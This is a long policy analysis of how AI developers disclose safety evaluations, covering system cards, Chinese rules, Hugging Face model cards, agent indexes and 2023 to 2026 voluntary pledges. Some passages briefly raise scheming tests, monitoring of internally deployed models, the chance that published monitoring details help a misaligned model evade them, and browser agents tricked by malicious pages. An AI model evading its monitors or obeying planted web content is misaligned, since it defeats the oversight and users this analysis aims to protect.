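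A company could treat a weaker model in much the same way. xAI reran most of the tests it had used on Grok 4 on Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, and reported that the new model had weaker dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that can serve harmful as well as legitimate ends (xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025)). OpenAI could have published a few pages of similar results for GPT-4.1 as evidence that the model belonged below the frontier. Instead, it asked the public to accept this from a ranking on general benchmarks.

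Critics often blamed the rush to release models. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first, and that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. This pressure may well explain some of the delays, but none of the three companies gave it as a reason.

Cases where a developer publishes no results are the hardest to assess. xAI might not have finished its tests, might have disliked the results, or might not have written them up. Hendrycks's statement made it less likely that xAI had run no tests at all, but outsiders had no other evidence of testing.

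### What companies reported by mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute went through the documents for each company's flagship model, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. For the five companies, its findings come to this:

| Reported for the model | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Muse Spark (Meta) | Grok 4.1 (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
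| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automation of AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheming and misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only deception and sycophancy |
| Manipulation of people | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Controlled trial of help with biology | No | No | No | No | No |
| Outside testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None specified |
| Independent review of the company's own evaluations | No | No | No | No | No |

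Meta's reporting changed the most. Critics had compared its Llama 4 card with Google's six-page document, but its report on Muse Spark is at least seventy pages long. Meta found that without safeguards the model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats, and it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower once the safeguards were in place.

The institute's entry for xAI was already out of date. xAI's April *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for harmful manipulation. The later *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on how much the model can help with research and development, which the institute had found missing.

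All five companies reported on biology and cyberattacks, but none reported a controlled trial with people for these models. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. This is a better test than a quiz of whether a model could help someone cause harm, because a person who has the right answers may still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version. Google could cite a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI had not mentioned one since GPT-5. These trials are slow, so companies probably can't run one for every release, but they could say more plainly which older trial they are relying on and why it still applies.

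Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on Gemini 3 Pro for more details of the evaluations. This avoids repetition, but readers have to work out which results belong to which model.

### What makes a result usable

A score on a dangerous-capability test means little without the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model was allowed. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking problem on each independent attempt, it scores 10% when allowed one attempt and about 72% (1 − 0.9^12) when allowed twelve and only one has to succeed. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI allowed twelve attempts on one set of hacking challenges and counted single attempts on another. Meta reported results on a public hacking benchmark for attempt counts ranging from one to thirty, which makes comparison easier.

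Readers also need to know how testers tried to draw out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. Testers can give the model more time to reason, provide software tools, or use a version trained not to refuse requests. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each described several such methods. For Grok 4.1, xAI said only that it had tested versions without safeguards.

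Human scores help readers judge whether a model's score is alarming, even when they can't see the test questions. OpenAI gave a private biology test to twelve people with PhDs and reported that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. For example, a model might give useful answers to 70% of dangerous questions with its safeguards off and 2% with them on. The 70% indicates what someone could get by stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards, and the drop to 2% indicates how much the safeguards stop. Publishing only the 2% would make the model look harmless, while publishing only the 70% would not show whether the safeguards worked.

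How a company should release a model depends on both whether the model has dangerous abilities and how reliably it refuses to use them. If it has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, the company may be able to offer it safely through its own servers, but should not let people download it, because they could remove the safeguards. If the model has no dangerous abilities but refuses poorly, releasing it may be fine, though the company needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger model.

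When Bowen and colleagues reviewed six developers in March 2025, only OpenAI had clearly reported results both with and without safeguards, for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not report how often that version still refused, or any results with safeguards on. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, although customers could easily remove them by fine-tuning the model. Meta published one sentence about its weapons tests for Llama 3.1, saying that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious people could do. The two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, gave no details of either kind of test.

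These gaps became more serious as models improved. Companies used to argue mainly that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI then began saying their best models might have such abilities, but safeguards would prevent misuse. Under that argument, evaluation results with safeguards on become a central part of the evidence.

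STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard proposed in August 2025, addresses several of these problems for chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. It comes with a three-page template, and following the standard would take very little work compared with running the tests.

Even a well-reported result is the company's own account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that published information rarely lets readers tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Outside testing helps only partly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their cards include about outside tests, and that the longest continuous access they had given a tester before a release was between two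 and three weeks. OpenAI's testers can publish freely about a model once it is public, but they need approval to publish what they found before its release.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a developer can leave undisclosed. Google used both internal and outside testers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but reported only the internal results in that section. The internal team ran no open-ended tests on chemistry, though the outside testers covered the subject.

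### Capability scores and safety scores

Companies usually report a model's capabilities in a form that makes comparison easy. In the May 2025 version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, for example, Google listed results on twelve capability benchmarks beside those of five models from other companies. Gemini scored 63.2% on a software engineering test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%.

Google's ordinary safety results were much harder to use. It listed five automated measures and compared the results only with those of its own older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Text violations of its content policies fell by 8.6 percentage points, but the table didn't give the starting rate, so the drop could have been from 10% to 1.4% or from 50% to 41.4%. Google had also changed the tests, so readers couldn't compare the numbers with those in earlier Gemini cards.

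The difference is partly justified. Companies have different content policies, so a shared test may not fit all of them. Google also keeps some of its safety prompts from the developers so that they can't train the model to pass. But neither reason prevents a company from publishing the actual rate of violations. Companies also have a much stronger commercial motive to make capability scores easy to compare than to do the same for safety scores.

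Developers can use the same test to assess risk or to report capability. Anthropic used CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds and reproduces software vulnerabilities, to assess cyber risk. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported GLM-5's CyberGym score of 43.2% as a capability result, without discussing risk.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies usually don't publish cards for unreleased models, which also biases the public record. If a company shelves a model because its safety tests went badly, there is no launch to prompt a report, so outsiders mostly see results from models that the company considered safe enough to sell. The company's own researchers may still find a shelved model useful.

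Companies can also start using a model internally before testing is complete. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished after the company had deployed the model broadly among its staff. Meta said it completed outside tests of Muse Spark before deploying it broadly to its own staff. The institute based its assessment of dangerous-capability testing on public releases because companies disclose too little about internal ones.

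*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of things developers should report, focusing on models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. It includes models that the public can also use, because the same model may have far more access and freedom inside the company.

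| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones, its scores on a few tests of AI research and programming, and its share of the company's internal computing |
| Use | What work it does, how long it runs without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors it, whether anyone has tried to make it fool the monitors, and how it scores on tests for misalignment |
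| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it would do about worrying behaviour |

Developers would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Anthropic has already done some of this. Before releasing its Mythos model, it published detailed results, which showed a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also reported that staff using the model estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity.

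The strongest objection to disclosure is that it could speed up the race it is meant to make safer. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing to internal AI research, its competitors might hurry to do the same. Details of monitoring could also help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators or auditors. They accept that this would not remove the risk of embarrassment, which may deter companies most. A company would find it awkward to admit that its models work for days without supervision, but outsiders need to know that to judge how much damage an internal failure could do.

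## How far does disclosure reach beyond the largest American developers?

All five companies that publish dangerous-capability results for their flagship models are American or have an American owner. The leading developers in China and France release capable models but publish little or nothing about severe risks. Hundreds of thousands of models from smaller developers have no documentation.

### Leading developers in China and Europe

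DeepSeek released a preview of V4, an open-weight model, in April 2026. Its technical report explains many tests of the model's abilities in detail but has no section on safety (DeepSeek, 2026). The report compares the larger version, V4-Pro, with five competing models on 22 measures of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. To estimate V4-Pro's rating in programming contests, for example, DeepSeek collected 114 problems from 14 contests, generated 32 candidate solutions to each, and described how it turned the results into a score. It also tested the model's creative writing in Chinese. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological or chemical tests for V4.

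This would matter less if V4-Pro were a weaker model. DeepSeek estimates that it is about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. It scored 80.6% on a test of fixing real software bugs, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google reported biological, chemical and cyber tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google also runs that model on its own servers and can restrict or withdraw it, while DeepSeek can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

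DeepSeek made V4-Pro generally available on August 13, almost sixteen weeks after the preview, according to the release list on its developer site. Google had defended its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro partly by calling the model a preview. That defence would be much weaker for an open-weight model, because once people have copied the weights, the developer can't withdraw a preview any more than a finished version.

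The Future of Life Institute found similar gaps at three other developers in mid-2026:

| Developer | Model | Biological and chemical tests | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 | Not mentioned | None |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.5 Max | Not mentioned | None |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5 | No details | None |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 3 | Not mentioned | None |

Z.ai's entry differs because the company apparently did run safety tests. The institute records that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of testing, but the institute found no details of what the tests covered or showed. Z.ai was also the only one of the four to answer the institute's survey. The institute considers it more open than other Chinese developers and gives it some credit for preparing for incidents and taking precautions when using models internally.

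The institute found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its Qwen models' tendencies towards misaligned behaviour. However, readers cannot learn from these disclosures whether Qwen could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute also found that Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds Qwen and the company's security staff.

None of the four companies publishes a behaviour specification or its chatbots' system prompts (the standing instructions it gives them). Google and Meta do not publish them either, so the gap between American and other developers is much wider for dangerous-capability results than for these two kinds of disclosure.

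Two more Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, are not in the institute's index, so outsiders check them less systematically. Their models still matter. DeepSeek chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as one of the two open models to compare with V4-Pro, and K2.6 scored higher on one of the programming tests, by 58.6% to 55.4%. MiniMax is one of the Seoul signatories without a framework, and Moonshot never signed.

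Naver, of South Korea, and G42 have published frameworks, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models are more prominent, have not. Publishing a framework doesn't oblige a company to publish its test results, but outsiders can at least ask Naver and G42 whether they have run the tests they described.

### What Chinese developers must do for regulators

China regulates generative AI mainly through registration and assessment before release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe the main rules, the Interim Measures of August 2023, in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The measures apply to models offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Developers must register these models with the authorities and pass a security assessment. To pass, a company has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination,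 respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

A voluntary Chinese national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, covers 31 kinds of risk, including harmful content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and unreliable service, and gives specific criteria for testing a model before release. Companies have a strong reason to follow it because regulators use it to judge whether they have met their binding duties. A company that fails to meet those duties may face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, and the authorities can suspend its service or revoke its licence.

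These rules are demanding, but they mostly concern content and ordinary security. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no binding national rule, and no national standard of any kind, that explicitly covered the severe risks of frontier AI or set out how to assess them. A company could therefore complete its registration without testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

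China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document first published in 2024 and updated in September 2025, includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks of AI. It recommends regular safety tests but doesn't require them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as possible high-risk abilities, but its section on testing covers only cyberattacks.

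Chinese companies have also made promises through an industry alliance with state backing. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed its AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix security flaws promptly. The alliance's tests include red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An updated version of the commitments in July 2025, signed by five more companies, added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this phrase may refer to catastrophic misuse. None of the promises described here requires a company to publish its results.

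The closest Chinese counterpart to an American safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets two kinds of threshold. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer adds protection and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks unacceptable risk and can lead the developer to restrict further development or cancel the release.

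The laboratory's framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and matches dangers to tests. One biological red line, for example, concerns making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, which the framework recommends measuring partly with two public sets of biology questions. Under the framework, developers should also predict a model's abilities before training it and continue monitoring it after release. But the laboratory wrote the framework as an example for other developers to adopt, and a company that hasn't adopted it doesn't have to follow it.

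### Does silence mean that nobody is testing?

The evidence doesn't fully support either of two explanations for the missing results. One is that the companies don't do the work, and the other is that they do it but report to the state instead of the public.

According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the evaluations. If the report is correct, DeepSeek had results on these two subjects and chose not to publish them. Its developer site also offers other companies a "model safety" tool, which suggests that at least some of its staff work on safety. Neither the report nor the tool shows how good the tests were, or whether DeepSeek has tested V4 for biological risks.

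The second explanation is partly right. Chinese regulators receive assessments that the public does not see, so a foreign reader who looks only at voluntary publications will underestimate how much safety work Chinese companies do. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they expect the government to set the rules. It also notes that they may take draft laws and standards as seriously as American companies take their own promises.

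However, if reports to the state were replacing publication, we would expect them to cover the subjects missing from the public documents, and the known requirements mostly cover other subjects. A regulator could learn a lot from a full assessment under GB/T 45654-2025 about whether a model produces banned or discriminatory content, but might learn nothing about whether it can help with a biological weapon. Companies could be sharing results on the missing subjects with officials informally, though there is little public evidence of this.

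Mistral is also a problem for the second explanation, because it publishes no more about severe risks than DeepSeek does and has no comparable duty to register its models in China. European law places its own duties on Mistral, but a simpler explanation may be that its leaders don't take these risks very seriously. The institute found that they consistently played down the risks of frontier AI and considered Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies.

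Chinese rules don't seem to prevent publication either. The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote openly about biological weapons and loss of control. In November 2025, a government-affiliated research institute published an assessment of fifteen code-generating models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get the models to produce complete code for an attack, the kind of result an American company might put in a system card.

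The large Chinese developers probably test for some severe risks, test more thoroughly for what regulators require, and publish little about either. Consistent with this, Z.ai told the institute that it would defer to government guidance on the most extreme risks, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". As long as that guidance remains voluntary or in draft, deferring to it doesn't commit the company to much.

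### Millions of open-weight models

DeepSeek and Alibaba are large companies that have research staff and answer to regulators. Most developers of open-weight models are much smaller, and many are individuals. They share their work mainly through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and displays any model cards their developers have written.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on the 1.86 million models then on the site. They found cards for 67% of them, which leaves more than 600,000 models without one. The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest had eleven characters.

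Many of these models are adaptations of other models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 known descendants on the site, some several generations removed. Developers had retrained some and compressed others to run on cheaper hardware. Laufer and colleagues found that over successive adaptations, the cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. This is unfortunate because the original developer's test results may no longer apply after retraining.

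Most of the gaps in documentation are probably harmless. The most downloaded model in the data, for example, detects explicit images, so there is no need to document whether it can plan a cyberattack. The missing 33% would be much more worrying if it included many adaptations of models as capable as V4-Pro, but the overall percentage doesn't show whether it does.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They found model cards (the documentation published with a model) for 498 of them (99.6%). They searched the cards for safety-related words, using a list based on a US government guide to the risks of generative AI, and counted 376 models (75.2%) with safety-related content. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy,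 which sets out what people may not do with the model.

Among these 500 models, a model's popularity was almost unrelated to how many of the words its card contained. The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain many of the words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, usually contained few. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because the cards don't refer to it.

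### Why a keyword is weak evidence of a safety test

The 75.2% figure does not mean that three-quarters of popular models have safety test results. A card can contain a word from the list for many reasons, and some of the words are very common in ordinary technical writing. The sentences in the last column are invented, but each would count as a match:

| Risk category | Cards with a match | Some of the search terms | A harmless sentence that matches |
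|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 288 | capabilities, availability, integrity | "This version has better coding capabilities." |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | 256 | capabilit-, chemi-, biolog-, danger- | "We improved its reasoning capability." |
| Harmful bias | 183 | bias, amplif-, discriminat- | "The attention layers have no bias terms." |
| Environmental impact | Not given | environment-, ecosystem | "Create a new Python environment first." |
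| Obscene or abusive content | Not given | synthetic, child, abuse | "We trained it on synthetic data." |

The two categories with the most matches are also the only two whose lists include a form of "capability". Developers often use this word to advertise their models, so it could account for a large share of the 256 cards that appear to mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Chae and colleagues could test this by removing the word and counting again.

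The search can also miss real tests. For example, it would miss a statement that a model "refused 97% of jailbreak prompts in our red-team exercise", because none of those words is on the list. It would also miss safety results that appear only in a longer report linked from the card. Even so, false matches are probably the larger problem, since many more cards advertise capabilities than report on red teaming.

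Cards that do discuss safety often contain only a general warning. Chae and colleagues give the example of a card stating that a model may generate harmful content, without saying what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. They propose a template for reporting observed behaviour instead. A developer would report, for example, how often the model refused direct requests for harmful help, what happened when a user disguised the request as fiction, how many prompts the test included, and whether a person or another model judged the answers.

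Reading the cards gives a better idea of their content than searching for words. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards on eleven subjects, marking each as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's design, its performance and the computing power it needed. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, but often only superficially. The cards they studied had 947 different section headings, including 97 for information about how to use a model, which helps explain why automated searches work poorly.

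If the 100 cards were a random sample, the 65% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Mamirov and colleagues chose the cards to cover a range of model types and sizes and don't describe the selection as random, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

The share of all Hugging Face models with a card that mentions safety evaluation is probably far below 44%. Multiplying the 67% of models that have a card by the 65% in this result gives about 44%, but that assumes the 65% holds for all cards. Half of all cards have fewer than about 240 words, and developers who write that little usually describe what the model does and how to run it.

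An even smaller study suggests that well-regarded cards have the same weakness. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten cards with a list of 43 ethical requirements. They took five at random from a group that earlier researchers had praised and five from models trending on Hugging Face. All ten explained the quality of the data, training or results, and six included some assessment of the risks of using the model. Only one described measures to make the model more robust or prevent harm, and none described protection against outside attacks. Ten cards are too few to estimate a percentage for all of Hugging Face, but the five praised cards should have been better than average.

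### Products built on other companies' models

Many companies buy access to a model instead of training one, and build products on it. Some of these products are agents, which can carry out a task in many steps with limited supervision. An agent may browse websites, send messages or change files, so its mistakes can do damage directly. The company that sells the agent decides which tools it can use and when it must ask for permission, and the underlying model's system card may not cover either decision.

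*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents available at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be general-purpose, publicly available and able to do most of a task independently. It also had to be important by some measure, such as high search volume or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The 30 are twelve chat applications, five browser agents and thirteen tools for automating office work.

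Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents (13%). Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent and found nothing public for 17% of all entries and 56% of the safety entries (135 of 240). Developers therefore disclosed much more about what their agents could do than about how they had tested them for safety.

The researchers used only public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, so a blank entry doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The index describes the market at the end of 2025, and some companies may have published evaluations since.

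Nearly all of the agents relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which do publish dangerous-capability results. A company that builds on one of these models could reasonably point to the developer's system card for its tests on biological weapons, because adding a web browser does little to increase the model's knowledge of biology. That argument fails for risks that depend on the product. If a browser agent can make purchases, for example, its buyers need to know how often a malicious web page can trick it into spending their money. The model's developer may never have tested that combination of tools and permissions.

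## Do companies keep their pledges to disclose?

AI companies have mostly kept promises to publish things that help sell their models, and have a fair record of publishing safety frameworks. They have done worse at publishing safety test results. The most detailed evidence concerns commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight commitments covered topics such as testing models by trying to make them misbehave, watermarking AI-generated images, and protecting model weights from theft. The government created no way to monitor whether the companies kept the commitments.

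In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company itself had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). The whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to satisfy a promise of "protecting children".

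The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, a difference of one indicator. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their summary but 23% in their detailed results. The averages differ because of Palantir, which gets full marks on this commitment in their table but zero in their text. Counting Palantir as zero gives 17%.

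Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. Under it, the companies agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, including safety evaluations and a discussion of risks to society. The average score on this commitment was 64%, well above the overall average. Anthropic met all seven indicators and Apple met one.

That 64% combines very different results for different kinds of information. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, and all except Apple reported uses they considered inappropriate. Only seven reported on risks to society, and only five reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies earned about 85% of the available points on the four indicators that cover capabilities, limitations and uses, but only a little over a third on the three that cover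 safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing.

Customers need to know what a model can do before they buy it, so a company would probably publish most of the first group even without a pledge. Wang and colleagues make this point about capabilities, which they think market forces clearly reward. Five out of sixteen (31%) is a better measure than 64% of whether companies kept their promise to disclose safety tests.

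### Why a zero may not be a broken promise

A company scored zero on a commitment whenever the researchers could not find enough public evidence that the company had kept it. For seven of the eight commitments, companies had not promised to publish such evidence. A company could therefore have scored zero for protecting its model weights even if it protected them extremely well but did not disclose this publicly.

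For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. They got it for their public agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Another company could have regularly briefed officials in private and still scored zero.

Silence is stronger evidence against a company on the reporting commitment, because a report that nobody can find fails at its main purpose. Still, some of the eleven companies that reported no safety evaluations may not have broken their pledge. The July 2023 signatories promised reports only for models beyond the industry frontier, a limit OpenAI cited for GPT-4.1. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and the July pledge may not have covered some of those models. Palantir and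 Scale AI are also odd companies to ask for model reports, because developing models is not their main business.

The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got 100% on watermarking, many of them because they had no model that produced audio or images. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

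The results also do not show how much the pledge changed. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. These six are large or prominent developers that have research staff and regularly publish, so they might have done about as well without signing. Testing this would require comparing the signatories' disclosures with those of similar companies that did not sign, or with what the signatories published beforehand.

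Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge on what they have done about each part of it and what they changed as a result. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and the actions it has taken on each, so readers who doubt its account know which actions to check.

### The G7 questionnaire

The G7 group of large industrial democracies produced a code of conduct through its Hiroshima AI Process, with eleven commitments for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a voluntary reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about matters such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. These are easier to compare than system cards because every company answers the same questions.

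About twenty organisations took part in the first round in spring 2025, many of them Japanese or American. They included telecoms companies such as NTT as well as frontier developers, so the total is a poor measure of how many of the companies with the most capable models took part.

The Future of Life Institute tracks participation by nine leading developers. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed reports, while Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not. That is three of nine, compared with five of nine for safety frameworks. Three of the six developers from G7 countries had filed. The Chinese companies have less reason to take part because China is not a G7 member.

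Meta and xAI have not filed reports under the G7 code, although both have published safety frameworks and test results that would provide much of the material. The work involved is therefore probably not what stops them. Both promised in Seoul to publish a framework, but companies did not sign up to the G7 code in the same way, so not filing breaks no pledge, and few people outside the field would notice.

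Outsiders can easily check whether a company has filed, but its answers are much harder to verify because they are self-reported and outsiders often have only the company's other publications to compare them with.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Companies made or endorsed three more pledges in the last four months of 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

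Under the accord, each company's outside auditor reports to a committee of its board. Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* points out that companies choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, and that the accord sets no penalties. The accord is weaker on disclosure than the 2023 commitments, in which five of the same six companies (all except xAI) promised public reports.

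One reason may be that the industry wrote much of the accord. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with it and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan 2026). Companies that draft their own pledge are likely to choose things they already do or don't mind doing. Four of the six companies, for example, already had outsiders test their models before release.

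The accord originally had no timetable. On December 3, the White House and the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Date | What each company will do | What outsiders will be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company announces |
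| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only what the company announces |
| December 31, 2026 | "Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls" | Whether the roadmap exists and what is in it |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only what the company announces |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Only what the company announces |

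The roadmap is the only item that a company must make public, so outsiders may not be able to tell how well it has done the other four, or whether it has done them at all. The auditors also have no set date to finish, so a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

The deadlines still improve the accord. With only six signatories, anyone will easily see on January 1 whether a roadmap is missing. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed a date.

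### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the French president Emmanuel Macron launched on November 9, contains much more about publication. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on that list.

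The developers promised to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a shared public repository (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026)). The evaluations will focus particularly on cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control.

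A repository like this would let readers find results in one place, compare companies more easily, and see which companies had submitted nothing. But if each company decides for itself what is sensitive, it could withhold an embarrassing result and call the omission a security measure. Some results do need to be withheld, so the signatories would have to agree on a rule for withholding them, or at least disclose that a result exists when they keep its details back.

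The French presidency's announcement set no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call had no means of enforcement. Without a deadline, it will be difficult to tell whether a company has broken its promise or is just slow to keep it.

Mistral will be the most informative signatory to watch because it publishes little or nothing about severe risks. New results from it would be better evidence that the Paris Call had an effect than contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft, which already publish a good deal and could fill a repository largely with existing material.

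### The Dumfries House Principles

The last of the three pledges can hardly be tested. On December 4, King Charles hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles named after the Scottish house where he had first gathered the executives in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, had led the confidential discussions that produced the text, and its aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

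It isn't clear which companies have signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), which also cites the BBC, reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. It also lists Amazon among the companies at the launch. Neither account names Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

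WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes the principle closest to a duty to publish, that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". This could mean publishing test results, telling users that they are talking to a machine, or designing models whose reasoning people can follow. The principles include no reporting requirement, so a company could publish nothing more for five years and still maintain that it was honouring them.

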